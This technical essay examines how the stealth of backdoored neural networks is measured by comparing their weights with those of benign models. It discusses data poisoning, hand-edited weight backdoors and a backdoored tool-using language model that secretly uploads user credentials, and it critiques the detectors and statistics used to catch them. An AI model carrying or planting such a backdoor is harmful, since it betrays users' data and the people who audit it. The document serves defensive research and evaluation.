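# Measuring the stealthiness of a backdoored model by comparing its parameters with those of benign models

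## Backdoored models and what it means for one to be stealthy

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but does what an attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or condition the attacker knows. A benign model does the same task and has no backdoor. Tests on ordinary inputs rarely distinguish the two, so researchers and auditors also measure how closely a suspect model's parameters resemble those of benign models. Papers on new attacks often present a close resemblance as evidence of stealth. How good that evidence is depends on what "stealthy" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three ways.

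### A street-sign classifier with a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier that recognises US street signs in photographs and gave it a backdoor. When a stop sign carries the trigger, a small sticker such as a yellow Post-it note, the classifier labels it a speed-limit sign. On photographs without the trigger, the backdoor lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

The classifier is a neural network, a calculation arranged in layers. Layer $i$ multiplies the previous layer's outputs $a_{i-1}$ by weights $w_i$, adds biases $b_i$ and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$. Its own outputs, called activations, are therefore $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's predictions on the training photographs match the labels well. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while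 the activations change with each photograph.

Image networks rely heavily on convolutional layers, which slide small blocks of weights, called filters, across their input and record how strongly each location matches the filter. The map of responses from one filter is a channel. In the street-sign classifier, one channel might respond to red edges and another to the corners of an octagon. With the backdoor, some channels might respond strongly to yellow squares, which is why several measures of stealthiness work channel by channel.

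Two percentages describe how well a backdoor works. Benign accuracy is the share of ordinary photographs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If 200 photographs show a stop sign with the note, and the classifier labels 190 of them as speed-limit signs, the ASR is 95%. A buyer who tests a model in the usual way, on held-out photographs, learns only its benign accuracy. None of those photographs shows the note, so the backdoored classifier passes. The buyer cannot measure the ASR without knowing the trigger.

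An evaluator who knows the trigger should report the ASR beside any claim of stealth, because a backdoor that doesn't work is also hard to find. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 backdoored image classifiers, and 15 of them had an ASR below 60%.

### How a backdoor gets in, and who can inspect the parameters

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker puts altered examples in a dataset, here stop signs with the note and the wrong label, and the victim unknowingly trains on them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, cites successful attacks that poisoned only 0.005% of the training data. The attacker doesn't need access to the parameters. The victim is in the best position to investigate, because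 they have the parameters, the data and the training recipe.

Buying or downloading a finished model is riskier. A malicious supplier can poison the data, change the training procedure or edit the parameters directly, and the user sees none of this. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the user must judge the model from the delivered parameters alone. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations take them from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data. A repository can run the same inspection before it offers a model for download.

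Some suppliers do not deliver a model's parameters and only answer queries through a hosted service. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls a detector "black-box" if it can only query the model and "white-box" if it receives the full description, including the weights. Comparing parameters requires white-box access, so a customer of a hosted service has to rely on someone else to do it.

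The remaining route is federated learning, in which many clients train on their own data and send model updates to a server that combines them. A car maker could train the street-sign classifier this way across its fleet. If one compromised car sends an update that carries the backdoor, the combined model then has the backdoor too. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists malicious client updates as a form of model poisoning.

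The protocol determines who can inspect that update. In ordinary federated learning, clients send their updates in clear text, as *DisAgg* (2026) describes, so the server can examine each one. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, has a category for defences that filter out suspicious updates before the server combines the rest. But an update can leak information about a client's private data, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. *CQSA* (2026) notes that this also limits the server's ability to detect misbehaving clients. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) made the stronger claim that the server provably cannot detect anomalies in individual updates unless the protocol itself includes the check. The server can still examine the combined model, where the malicious update is mixed with all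 the others.

Malicious updates can be hard to identify even when the server sees every update, because benign updates also differ from one another. Cars in Arizona and Norway, for example, photograph different roads and so produce different updates, which means an unusual update is not necessarily malicious.

### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Many papers use "stealthy" to mean resistant to existing defences. Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, describe research on stealthiness as the effort to make attacks more resistant to defences. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, define it in general terms as the extent to which a defender can counter the attack. They doubt that one formal definition could fit all defences, because defences work on different principles. Some look for outliers among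 the training examples, while others rely on the fact that networks tend to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. In their experiments, they therefore run a set of defences and record how far the ASR falls.

This meaning is practical, since a defender wants to know whether the available tools work. For tools that label a whole model as clean or backdoored, evaluators need both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Suppose an evaluator runs a detector on 50 street-sign classifiers, 10 backdoored and 40 benign, and it flags 9 of the backdoored models and 4 of the benign ones. The detection rate is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%.

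A detection rate and a false positive rate need to be read together. A detector that flags every model has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%, and a detector with a very strict threshold may flag nothing, which makes any attack look stealthy. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the models are backdoored. In a repository of 1,000 classifiers with 10 backdoored ones, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate would flag about 9 backdoored models and 99 benign ones, so only one in twelve flagged models would be backdoored. Some false alarms may also point to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that benign models can pick up "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts in the training data that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger.

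Defining stealth as resistance to defences is limited because the result holds only for the defences tested. Xu and Koffas tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that attacks designed to hide their triggers or their internal representations often failed against defences that examine parameters. An evaluator who left out those defences would have called the attacks stealthy. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the outcome as a cat-and-mouse game, in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other's advances.

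Other papers call a model stealthy when some measured difference from a benign model is small. *BadBlocks* (2025), which concerns backdoors in image-generating models, averages the absolute difference between each weight of the backdoored model and the corresponding weight of the original. The average was much smaller than for an earlier type of attack, and the paper presents this as a sign that the backdoor is well concealed. The measurement ranks the two attacks by distance from the original, but by itself it doesn't show how far a copy fine-tuned without a backdoor would have moved, or what a detector would catch.

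*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) is more careful about the same step. It measures the footprint in a language model's outputs, comparing the modified model's next-token predictions with the original's on eight fixed prompts. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The modified model passes if the average divergence stays below 0.01 on every prompt. For comparison, two benign copies of a different model, GPT-2, differed by 0.0566 on average when trained identically except for the random seed. The paper warns that other detectors may still catch a model that passes.

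The strictest meaning of stealthy is that a backdoored model is indistinguishable from benign ones. Under the cryptographic definition used by Goldwasser and colleagues, no detector that runs in a reasonable time can tell a backdoored classifier from one that an honest trainer would have produced. In the example of the 50 classifiers, every such detector, including those not yet built, would flag backdoored and benign models at nearly the same rate. Establishing this takes a mathematical proof, because testing can only cover detectors that already exist. The known proofs cover particular constructions and rest on assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Choudhary and colleagues observe that most later attack papers still supported their claims of stealth with ad hoc metrics or tests against specific defences.

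A model can be stealthy in one of these senses but not in another. Two benign training runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, so a backdoored model could be far from any particular benign model and still be indistinguishable from benign models as a group. A supplier might also change a few weights in a well-known public model. The distance between the two models would be tiny, but anyone with a copy of the original could find the change by comparing the files.

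### Footprints in the input, the features and the parameters

Tajalli and colleagues use "latent stealthiness" for the ideal property that a backdoor's presence is hard to distinguish from benign behaviour under the relevant inspections. They treat it as unobservable because no finite set of metrics, visual checks or defences can cover every way of looking for a backdoor. They therefore measure the footprints a backdoor leaves, and use the results of defences only as an outside check. A defence succeeds by exploiting a footprint, but it may fail because it checks the wrong place or uses a badly chosen threshold.

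The evidence from footprints is lopsided in the same way. A detector can use a large footprint, but a small one shows only that this measurement found little.

Their study looks for footprints in three places, which the stop sign makes concrete:

- The input footprint is the change that the trigger makes to the photograph. An evaluator compares the sign with and without the note, pixel by pixel or with a measure of how different the two pictures look to a person. A Post-it note changes a few pixels a great deal, whereas a slight warping of the whole image changes many pixels a little, and different metrics favour one or the other.
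- The feature footprint lies in the activations, usually those of the layer just before the output. If stop signs with the note form their own cluster there, apart from genuine speed-limit signs, the model is representing triggered inputs in a way that a defender could notice.
- The parameter footprint lies in the model's internal machinery. The evaluator asks whether the backdoor depends on a few neurons, channels or weights that are unusually sensitive to the trigger or have unusual influence on the output.

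Feature and parameter footprints are easy to confuse because activations depend on parameters. A feature footprint also depends on which photographs the evaluator runs through the model, while a parameter footprint concerns the mechanism that produces the response. Two models can arrange the same photographs into similar clusters through different mechanisms.

A backdoor that leaves few traces in one place often leaves more elsewhere. Xu and Koffas conjecture that this happens because an attack that barely changes the image gives the network little to detect, so the network has to respond very strongly to that small change. They also argue that parameters are worth examining because a backdoor has to end up in them whatever its trigger looks like. This is mostly right, but Reese and colleagues describe an exception called the architecture backdoor. The attacker alters the network's structure,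 for example its activation functions, and leaves the weights alone, so a comparison of weights would miss the backdoor.

"Parameter footprint" also covers two kinds of measurement. The average weight difference in *BadBlocks* measures how far the parameters moved from a benign original. Tajalli and colleagues use channel measures to check whether the backdoor is concentrated in a few components. A backdoor can be concentrated in one conspicuous channel even when the parameters have moved very little overall.

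The measurements also differ in what the evaluator needs. Of the metrics in the October 2026 study, only one, an estimate of how strongly each channel can amplify its input, can be computed from the model's weights alone. The others require clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned training examples. A researcher who planted the backdoor has all of these, but someone who downloaded a street-sign classifier has only the weights and perhaps some photographs, and doesn't know whether the model responds to a trigger such as a yellow note.

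## What "parameter distribution" can mean, and which benign models to compare with

An evaluator who has only a model's weights can check whether their distribution looks benign. The result depends on what "parameter distribution" means, because researchers use the term for three different objects, and a backdoored model can match benign models in one of them while differing in another. The result also depends on which benign models the evaluator chooses.

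### Three objects with one name

The weight histogram is the distribution of individual weight values within one model, layer or tensor (a stored array of weights). To draw it for a layer, the evaluator counts how many of the layer's weights fall in each range of values. The histogram doesn't show where in the layer each value sits.

If the evaluator writes all the weights in a fixed order as one list $\theta = (\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_D)$, the model becomes a point in $D$-dimensional space, and the position of that point does keep that record. The evaluator can then measure the distance between this point and the point for any other model of the same design.

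The model distribution is the probability distribution over whole models that a training procedure can produce. A number called the seed determines the random numbers that training uses to set the initial weights and order the examples. Each new seed gives a new $\theta$, so one training run is one draw from the model distribution. A downloaded classifier with ten million weights provides ten million values for a histogram, but only one draw from the model distribution.

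A network with four weights is enough to show that these objects come apart. It passes one number $x$ through two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output, and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$$

ReLU, a common non-linear function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With $w = (1, 3)$ and $a = (2, -1)$, the output for any positive $x$ is $2x - 3x = -x$. The table compares this network with three altered copies.

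| Network | $(w_1, w_2)$ | $(a_1, a_2)$ | Output for $x > 0$ | Same histogram in each layer? | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3) | (2, −1) | $-x$ | yes | 0 |
| First layer shuffled | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | $5x$ | yes | 2.83 |
| Hidden units swapped | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | $-x$ | yes | 5.10 |
| One unit rescaled | (10, 3) | (0.2, −1) | $-x$ | no | 9.18 |

Shuffling the first layer's weights changes the function but not the layer's histogram. Swapping the hidden units together with their connections preserves the function, because the output adds the same two terms in the other order, but it moves the weight vector almost twice as far as the shuffle does. In the last copy, multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weight by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes the histogram but not the function, because the two changes cancel in the output.

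Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey such transformations in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The freedom to reorder hidden units is called permutation symmetry, and the number of possible reorderings grows very quickly with network size. For a fully connected network with $n_l$ units in hidden layer $l$, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives at least $\prod_l n_l!$ reorderings that preserve the function. Two hidden layers of 100 units allow nearly $10^{316}$. In a convolutional network, the evaluator can reorder whole channels in this way, but rearranging the weights inside a filter produces a different filter.

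The model distribution differs from both of the other objects. Suppose an honest trainer produces the original network or its swapped twin with equal probability. A dishonest trainer does the same with the shuffled network and its swapped twin, which has $w = (1, 3)$ and $a = (-1, 2)$. All four networks have the same histogram in each layer. Each individual weight also has the same distribution under both trainers. For example, $w_1$ is 1 half of the time and 3 the other half. Yet the trainers never produce the same network, and a detector can always distinguish them by computing $w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$. Distance would mislead the evaluator here, because the original is 5.10 from its honest twin but only 2.83 and 4.24 from the two dishonest networks.

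Rearrangement matters just as much in networks of practical size. In *Train-by-Reconnect*, Qiu and Suda (2020) trained image classifiers by rearranging their random initial weights without changing the values. They ran an ordinary training algorithm for a number of steps, then rearranged the initial weights feeding each neuron to match the rank order of the trained ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one such network reached a test error of about 0.24%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. Its weights still had the same histogram as before training.

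Cai, Chen and Qiao (2024) proved in *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* that rearranging a fixed set of evenly spaced weights lets a wide enough ReLU network approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as desired. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) found that randomly shuffling partly trained weights within layers reduced performance to no better than with the original initial weights. An unchanged weight histogram therefore puts no general limit on how much a model's behaviour has changed.

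### How far benign models lie from one another

To interpret a suspect model's distance from a benign one, an evaluator needs to know how far benign models usually lie from one another. Suppose a suspect street-sign classifier lies at a distance of 50 from a benign one. That is ordinary if benign classifiers usually lie between 48 and 53 from one another, but if they usually lie within 5, something unusual has happened to the suspect.

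That spread is very wide for positions. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) trained copies of VGG16, a standard image classifier, on a dataset of small photographs. They compared the copies layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two weight vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two copies with different seeds had similarities between −0.009 and 0.072. Two copies that shared a seed and differed only through random alterations to the training images had similarities between 0.45 and 0.98.

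Two vectors of equal length $r$ with cosine similarity $c$ lie $r\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart. Layers trained from different seeds, whose similarity is near 0, are therefore about $1.4r$ apart, farther than either is from a layer of zeros. Even at a similarity of 0.45, the lowest in the same-seed pair, the distance would be about $1.05r$. *Stuck in a What?* (2016) also found that networks with identical initial weights ended far apart when only the order of the training data differed.

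Weight histograms vary much less between seeds than weight vectors do. When Tian and colleagues repeatedly trained three types of image classifier, the variance of each layer's weights, a measure of the histogram's width, stayed consistent from run to run. A small shift in a histogram can therefore be more informative than a large distance between weight vectors, if the suspect and benign models share a training recipe.

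Benign models trained in different ways also differ in their weights. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen datasets, training algorithms and other settings, then trained other classifiers to recognise those settings from the weights. The method of choosing the initial weights had the most distinctive effect, but the dataset and the training algorithm had recognisable effects too. An evaluator who compares a benign suspect with models trained differently may therefore find a real difference that has nothing to do with a backdoor.

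The number of benign models limits the strength of the evidence. Suppose the evaluator has $M$ of them and gives every model a score, such as its distance from a common starting point. If the suspect is also benign and comes from the same training procedure, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of $M + 1$ scores, so it has the highest score with probability $1/(M+1)$. This probability is 50% with one benign model and falls to 5% with 19. With only one benign model, the evaluator also can't tell whether a gap between the scores is large, because one score doesn't show how much benign models vary.

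### Choosing the benign reference

The evaluator compares the suspect model with a benign reference, which can be one model or a set of models. The evaluator can also use a theoretical curve instead. These options differ in the resources they require and in which differences unrelated to the backdoor remain in the comparison.

| Benign reference | Cost | Who can obtain it | Innocent differences that remain |
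|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal bell curve | Almost nothing | Anyone with the weights | Seed, data, training length, fine-tuning and the model's design |
| Public base checkpoint | A download | Anyone, if the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of a known public model | Everything about the fine-tuning, including its data, length and seed |
| Matched benign control | One training run | Whoever has the recipe and clean data, such as a victim of poisoning or a well-informed repository | Seed |
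| Clean models from different seeds | Many training runs | The same people, with a larger budget | Any mismatch in data, training length or fine-tuning |
| Other clients' updates | Almost nothing | A federated-learning server that sees individual updates | Each client's data, amount of local training and seed |

A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is an attractive reference because the weights in many layers come close to one. *WaterSIC* (2026) compared the weights of Llama-2-7B, a public language model, with a Gaussian using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution functions. The gap was below 1% in every layer for most types of weight matrix. The query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each word in a text draws on the others, fitted worst. Their tails were slightly heavier, meaning they had more extreme values than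 a Gaussian predicts.

Researchers disagree about how widely model weights follow a Gaussian distribution. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) concludes from summary statistics that the weights of large models do. *Learning from Students* (2024) found that Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails, was a better fit for most of the language models it examined. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) found heavy tails in the lower layers of a small image classifier and nearly Gaussian weights in the higher layers. Since the shape varies by layer and by model, a departure from the Gaussian is weak evidence of tampering.

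The most detailed evidence comes from *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026), which examined 12 released language models. Ding took the absolute values of the weights in each matrix, set aside the smallest and largest tenth, and fitted a Weibull distribution to the rest. This distribution has a shape parameter and a scale parameter, and Gaussian weights give a shape of about 1.20. In the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, every model's median shape was between 1.186 and 1.204.

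That agreement hides large changes in the weights. In the five models for which Ding had the initial weights, training moved the feed-forward weights far from their initial values but barely changed the shape of their distribution. Comparing weights with a bell curve can also raise false alarms. Of the 11 Qwen models Ding examined, all seven with 3 billion or more parameters had an extra group of unusually small weights in their early layers, so an evaluator who treated the bell curve as the definition of benign would have flagged all seven.

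A public base checkpoint, the model from which the supplier started fine-tuning, is a much closer match. The suspect model starts from the same weights, so it differs from the checkpoint only through fine-tuning, not through the original seed or training data. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SilentCall*, a paper on backdoors in language models that operate software tools, that fine-tuning always changes the weights, so a change alone is not evidence of a backdoor. The base checkpoint also has to be benign. If it already contains a backdoor, the suspect inherits it, and the comparison won't reveal it.

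Pallakonda and colleagues therefore also trained a benign control model, using the suspect's recipe and data minus the poisoned examples, and checked whether the suspect had moved farther from the base model than the control had. They consider this audit feasible for model repositories and safety teams but not for ordinary users. They also warn that a supplier may misstate the recipe, and they did not test how closely the recipes must match for the audit to work.

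Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can make a matched control most easily, because they know which examples to remove. A repository's operators lack this information, so they would have to train a control on data they trust, which may differ from the supplier's clean data in ways unrelated to the backdoor. Removing examples can also shorten training, so the evaluator should compare models after the same number of training steps. Even then, estimating the variation between seeds requires more than one control.

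Training several clean models from different seeds provides that estimate by sampling the model distribution directly. Each additional model takes more compute, which rules the method out for the largest models. The method also requires a known training procedure. Choudhary and colleagues note that a pretrained model from a public repository has no canonical distribution of clean weights, so they had to construct a clean reference for their proof.

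A federated-learning server gets its comparison set from the clients. Usually, all clients start each round from the same model, so their initial weights don't differ. Their data still differ, as with the cars in Arizona and Norway, and one car may train for longer than another. Nobody has verified that the other clients are benign, and if many of them are malicious, their updates shift the baseline the server uses for comparison.

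### A detector fitted only to clean networks

In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) used a set of clean models to learn what normal weights look like, then looked for outliers. Their detector requires clean training data and enough computing power to train the clean models, but no backdoored examples or knowledge of the trigger.

They trained 30 clean and 22 backdoored versions of FaceNet, a face-recognition network, using a dataset of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. Each backdoor made the network recognise one particular person as another when a digital trigger appeared in the photograph. They chose the pair at random for each network. They varied the trigger across 11 of the backdoored networks and its location across the other 11. Every network started from the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning changed only the last linear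 layer and a normalisation layer.

The detector examines the last linear layer, a matrix of 512 by 1,792 weights, in four steps:

1. It cuts the matrix into 1,792 vectors of 512 numbers and pools the vectors from 18 clean networks, which gives 32,256 vectors.
2. It shortens each vector to 76 numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. These 76 numbers retain 95% of the variance.
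3. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to the pool. This describes the vectors as a collection of clusters, each with a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions.
4. It scores a new network by multiplying together the probability densities $p(x_j)$ that the mixture gives to the network's vectors, $\prod_{j=1}^{1792} p(x_j)$. A score below a threshold marks the network as backdoored.

Unnervik and Marcel also split the matrix along its other dimension, into 512 vectors of 1,792 numbers, and reduced each vector to 297 numbers. They tested both versions on the 12 remaining clean networks and all 22 backdoored ones.

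They had too few networks to reserve some for choosing a threshold, so they instead reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen clean network scores higher than a randomly chosen backdoored one. The AUC was 1.0 for both groups of backdoored networks and both ways of cutting the matrix, so every backdoored network scored below all 12 clean ones.

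A perfect AUC shows that some threshold separates these networks, but a defender has to choose the threshold before knowing which networks are backdoored. Unnervik and Marcel suggest setting it from clean networks alone, by deciding what share of them the detector may wrongly reject. Twelve test networks are too few to check whether the detector stays within that share. Even if a threshold fixed in advance had produced no false alarms on them, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

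The shared starting weights probably made detection easier. The best-fitting mixture had 1,792 clusters, the same as the number of vectors in the layer, so each cluster would contain on average one vector from each of the 18 networks. Unnervik and Marcel interpret this as a sign that training converges to similar weights despite different seeds. A simpler explanation is that matching vectors started with the same values and fine-tuning changed them little. The VGG16 copies that Tian and colleagues trained from different seeds had almost unrelated weights, and networks like those would probably not form such clusters. Pooling the vectors removes the effect of their order, but not the effect of the order of the numbers inside each vector, which is arbitrary when networks train from scratch because of permutation symmetry.

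The researchers also knew which layers to examine, since fine-tuning could change only two. They acknowledge that a defender who doesn't know the right layer may have to fit separate models for several. During training, Unnervik and Marcel gave extra weight to errors on the two people involved in each backdoor, and a clean network has no such pair. If the clean networks were trained without a similar adjustment, the detector may have responded partly to the weighting and not only to the poisoned photographs. The paper also gives no attack success rates, so it is unclear how well the 22 backdoors worked.

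## Comparing the histograms of individual weights

Unnervik and Marcel needed 18 clean networks to fit their detector. An evaluator with only one benign reference model can make a much simpler comparison by plotting each layer's weight histogram for both models and measuring how much the histograms differ. The result depends on how the evaluator measures the difference.

### Four measures of difference

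The KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance both start from the cumulative distribution function. For a layer of the benign reference, $F(x)$ is the share of weights that are less than or equal to $x$, and $G(x)$ is the same share for the suspect. On a graph, each function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. The KS statistic $D$ is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, and the Wasserstein distance $W$ is the area between them:

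$$D = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)| \qquad\qquad W = \int |F(x) - G(x)|\,dx$$

$W$ is also the average distance that the weights would have to move to turn one histogram into the other by the shortest route.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergences usually require the evaluator to sort the weights into bins first. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reference's weights in bin $k$, $q_k$ the share of the suspect's weights, and $m_k$ the average of the two. Then

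$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{p_k} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The KL divergence changes if the two models swap places, and it becomes infinite if the suspect has weights in a bin that is empty in the reference. The JS divergence is symmetric and always lies between 0 and 1 bit. Both divergences here compare the weights inside two models, not the distributions of models that two training procedures produce. The KL test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* compares the models' outputs instead.

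A layer with ten weights shows how the four measures differ. In the reference, the weights are −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The bins are 0.1 wide and centred on multiples of 0.1.

| Change to the ten weights | KS | KL (bits) | JS (bits) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move one weight from 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| Move one weight from 0 to 2 | 0.1 | infinite | 0.055 | 0.2 |
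| Add 0.01 to every weight | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

When one weight moves from 0 to 0.1, the share of weights at or below 0 falls from 7 in 10 to 6 in 10. The curves are therefore 0.1 apart between 0 and 0.1 and coincide elsewhere, so the KS statistic is 0.1 and the area between them is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The bin around 0 now holds 30% of the weights instead of 40%, and the bin around 0.1 holds 30% instead of 20%. The KL divergence is $0.3\log_2(0.3/0.4) + 0.3\log_2(0.3/0.2) \approx 0.051$.

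Moving the same weight to 2 leaves the KS statistic unchanged, because this statistic depends on how many weights cross a given value, not how far they move. The Wasserstein distance grows twentyfold. The JS divergence also rises, to 0.055, because the weight lands in a bin that was empty, but it would have the same value if the weight had moved to 0.3 or 200. The KL divergence is infinite. Software often avoids this by adding a small constant to every empty bin, but the result then depends on the constant.

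Both divergences depend on the choice of bins. In the example, adding 0.01 to every weight leaves each one in its old bin, so both divergences are 0. If the bins were 0.01 wide, every weight would change bins, the KL divergence would be infinite and the JS divergence would be 1, its maximum. An evaluator who reports either divergence should therefore report the bins too. The KS statistic needs no bins, but its value of 0.4 is unusually high here because four of the weights are exactly 0. For a smooth bell curve of the same width, the same shift would give about 0.04.

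The Wasserstein distance is in the same units as the weights, so a value of 0.01 can be large in one layer and negligible in another. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the layer's weights makes layers easier to compare. For two tensors of the same size, the Wasserstein distance is the average difference between their weights when both sets are sorted and paired in order, which is the lowest average any pairing can give. *BadBlocks* averages the differences between weights at the same position, so its result is never smaller than the Wasserstein distance. The paper's appendix presents this average as evidence about the "parameter distribution", although it can be large even when the two histograms are identical.

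### Hand-edited networks that look normal

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) made an early comparison of this kind in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They backdoored image classifiers by editing the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data, then checked whether the edits were visible in the distribution of the weights. For this check, they used a small network that reads house numbers in photographs, because their edits had changed a larger share of its weights than in any other network they tested.

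Hong and colleagues plotted histograms of each layer's weights for a clean network, a network backdoored through poisoned data and a hand-edited network. In all three, the weights closely followed a normal distribution centred on zero. They concluded that a defender would struggle to tell the networks apart, even with a clean model for comparison. They had expected this, since they had edited only a few neurons and introduced no extreme values. Hand-edited networks of this design still had an ASR between 96% and 100%, depending on the trigger.

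The appendix gives no test statistic, so the conclusion rests on how the plots look. The first layer of this network has about 786,000 weights, since each of its 256 units receives a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. With samples that large, a KS test can detect a gap of about 0.2 percentage points between two independent samples, which is far too small to see in a plot. A test this sensitive might also detect harmless differences between two clean networks with different seeds, so Hong and colleagues would have needed several clean networks to interpret the result.

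### An audit of tool-using language models

Pallakonda and colleagues used the KS statistic on a much subtler comparison. They fine-tuned two public language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to operate a computer by issuing commands. For each size, they trained a backdoored model and a matched benign control. Once the system date reached 2026, the backdoored models issued an additional command that uploaded the user's credentials, with an ASR of 99.6% for the 4B model and 99.7% for the 8B model.

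For each tensor, the audit takes a random sample of 100,000 entries and computes the KS statistic between the fine-tuned model's values and the base model's. The largest KS statistic over the measured tensors represents the whole model.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign control, end of training (step 200) | 0.0030 | 0.0280 |
| Poisoned model, end of training (step 398) | 0.0067 | 0.0410 |
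| Ratio to the control | 2.20 | 1.46 |
| Poisoned model at step 199 | 0.0058 | 0.0352 |
| Ratio to the control | 1.95 | 1.25 |

All of these gaps are small. A KS statistic of 0.0067 means that the two cumulative curves differ by at most 0.67 percentage points, although the backdoor works almost every time. But the poisoned model had a higher value than the control in every tensor that Pallakonda and colleagues measured. The largest values came from the feed-forward part of the early layers.

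The audit needs a control of the same size and recipe. In the table, the benign 8B model's KS value is four times as high as the poisoned 4B model's, so any fixed threshold that caught the poisoned model would also flag the benign one.

### Did the poisoned examples cause the larger gap?

Removing the poisoned examples halves the training data, so the benign control finished after 200 steps and the poisoned model after 398. The poisoned model might have moved farther only because it trained for longer. To check this, Pallakonda and colleagues compared the control with a copy of the poisoned model saved at step 199. The ratio fell from 2.20 to 1.95 for the 4B model and from 1.46 to 1.25 for the 8B model. They also found that the control's KS value grew by only about 5% between steps 100 and 200 and concluded that the number of steps could not explain the gap.

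This check is useful but incomplete because it doesn't match the models' learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment. In the paper's recipe, the learning rate rises briefly and then falls towards zero by the end of the run. At step 200 the control had finished its schedule, while the poisoned model was halfway through its own and still learning quickly. Summed over all steps, the poisoned model's learning rate is about 1.6 times the control's. The 5% growth figure was measured while the control's learning rate was already falling, so it may understate the effect of longer training.

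The two models were also trained on different numbers of distinct examples. By the midpoint, the poisoned model had been trained once on each of about 6,400 examples, whereas the control had been trained twice on each of about 3,200. Training the control for the same number of steps, with additional benign examples in place of the poisoned ones, would remove both differences.

A greater weakness is that Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one benign control for each model size, with a different seed from the poisoned model's. If poisoning had no effect on the KS value, the poisoned model would still have the higher value half of the time. Its value was higher in every tensor, but all the tensors come from the same training run, so this adds less evidence than the number of tensors suggests. The paper also reports nearly identical KS values for two further poisoned versions of each model,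 but both were continuations of the first poisoned model, so they are not independent samples.

Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a single control. They report that a KS ratio above 1.3 separates the poisoned models from the controls in their data, but the 8B model's ratio at step 199 is only 1.25. They then rely on a comparison of activations, which separates the 8B models but hardly the 4B models.

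Training more controls would be feasible at this scale. One fine-tuning run of the 4B model took about 25 minutes on four graphics processors, so the 19 controls needed for a 5% false positive rate would take at most eight hours. For another experiment, the same researchers trained 161 copies of the 4B model with varying amounts of poisoned data, and many of these copies did not acquire a working backdoor. Auditing them would show whether the KS value rises with the backdoor itself or just with the additional data.

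### Were the sampled entries the same?

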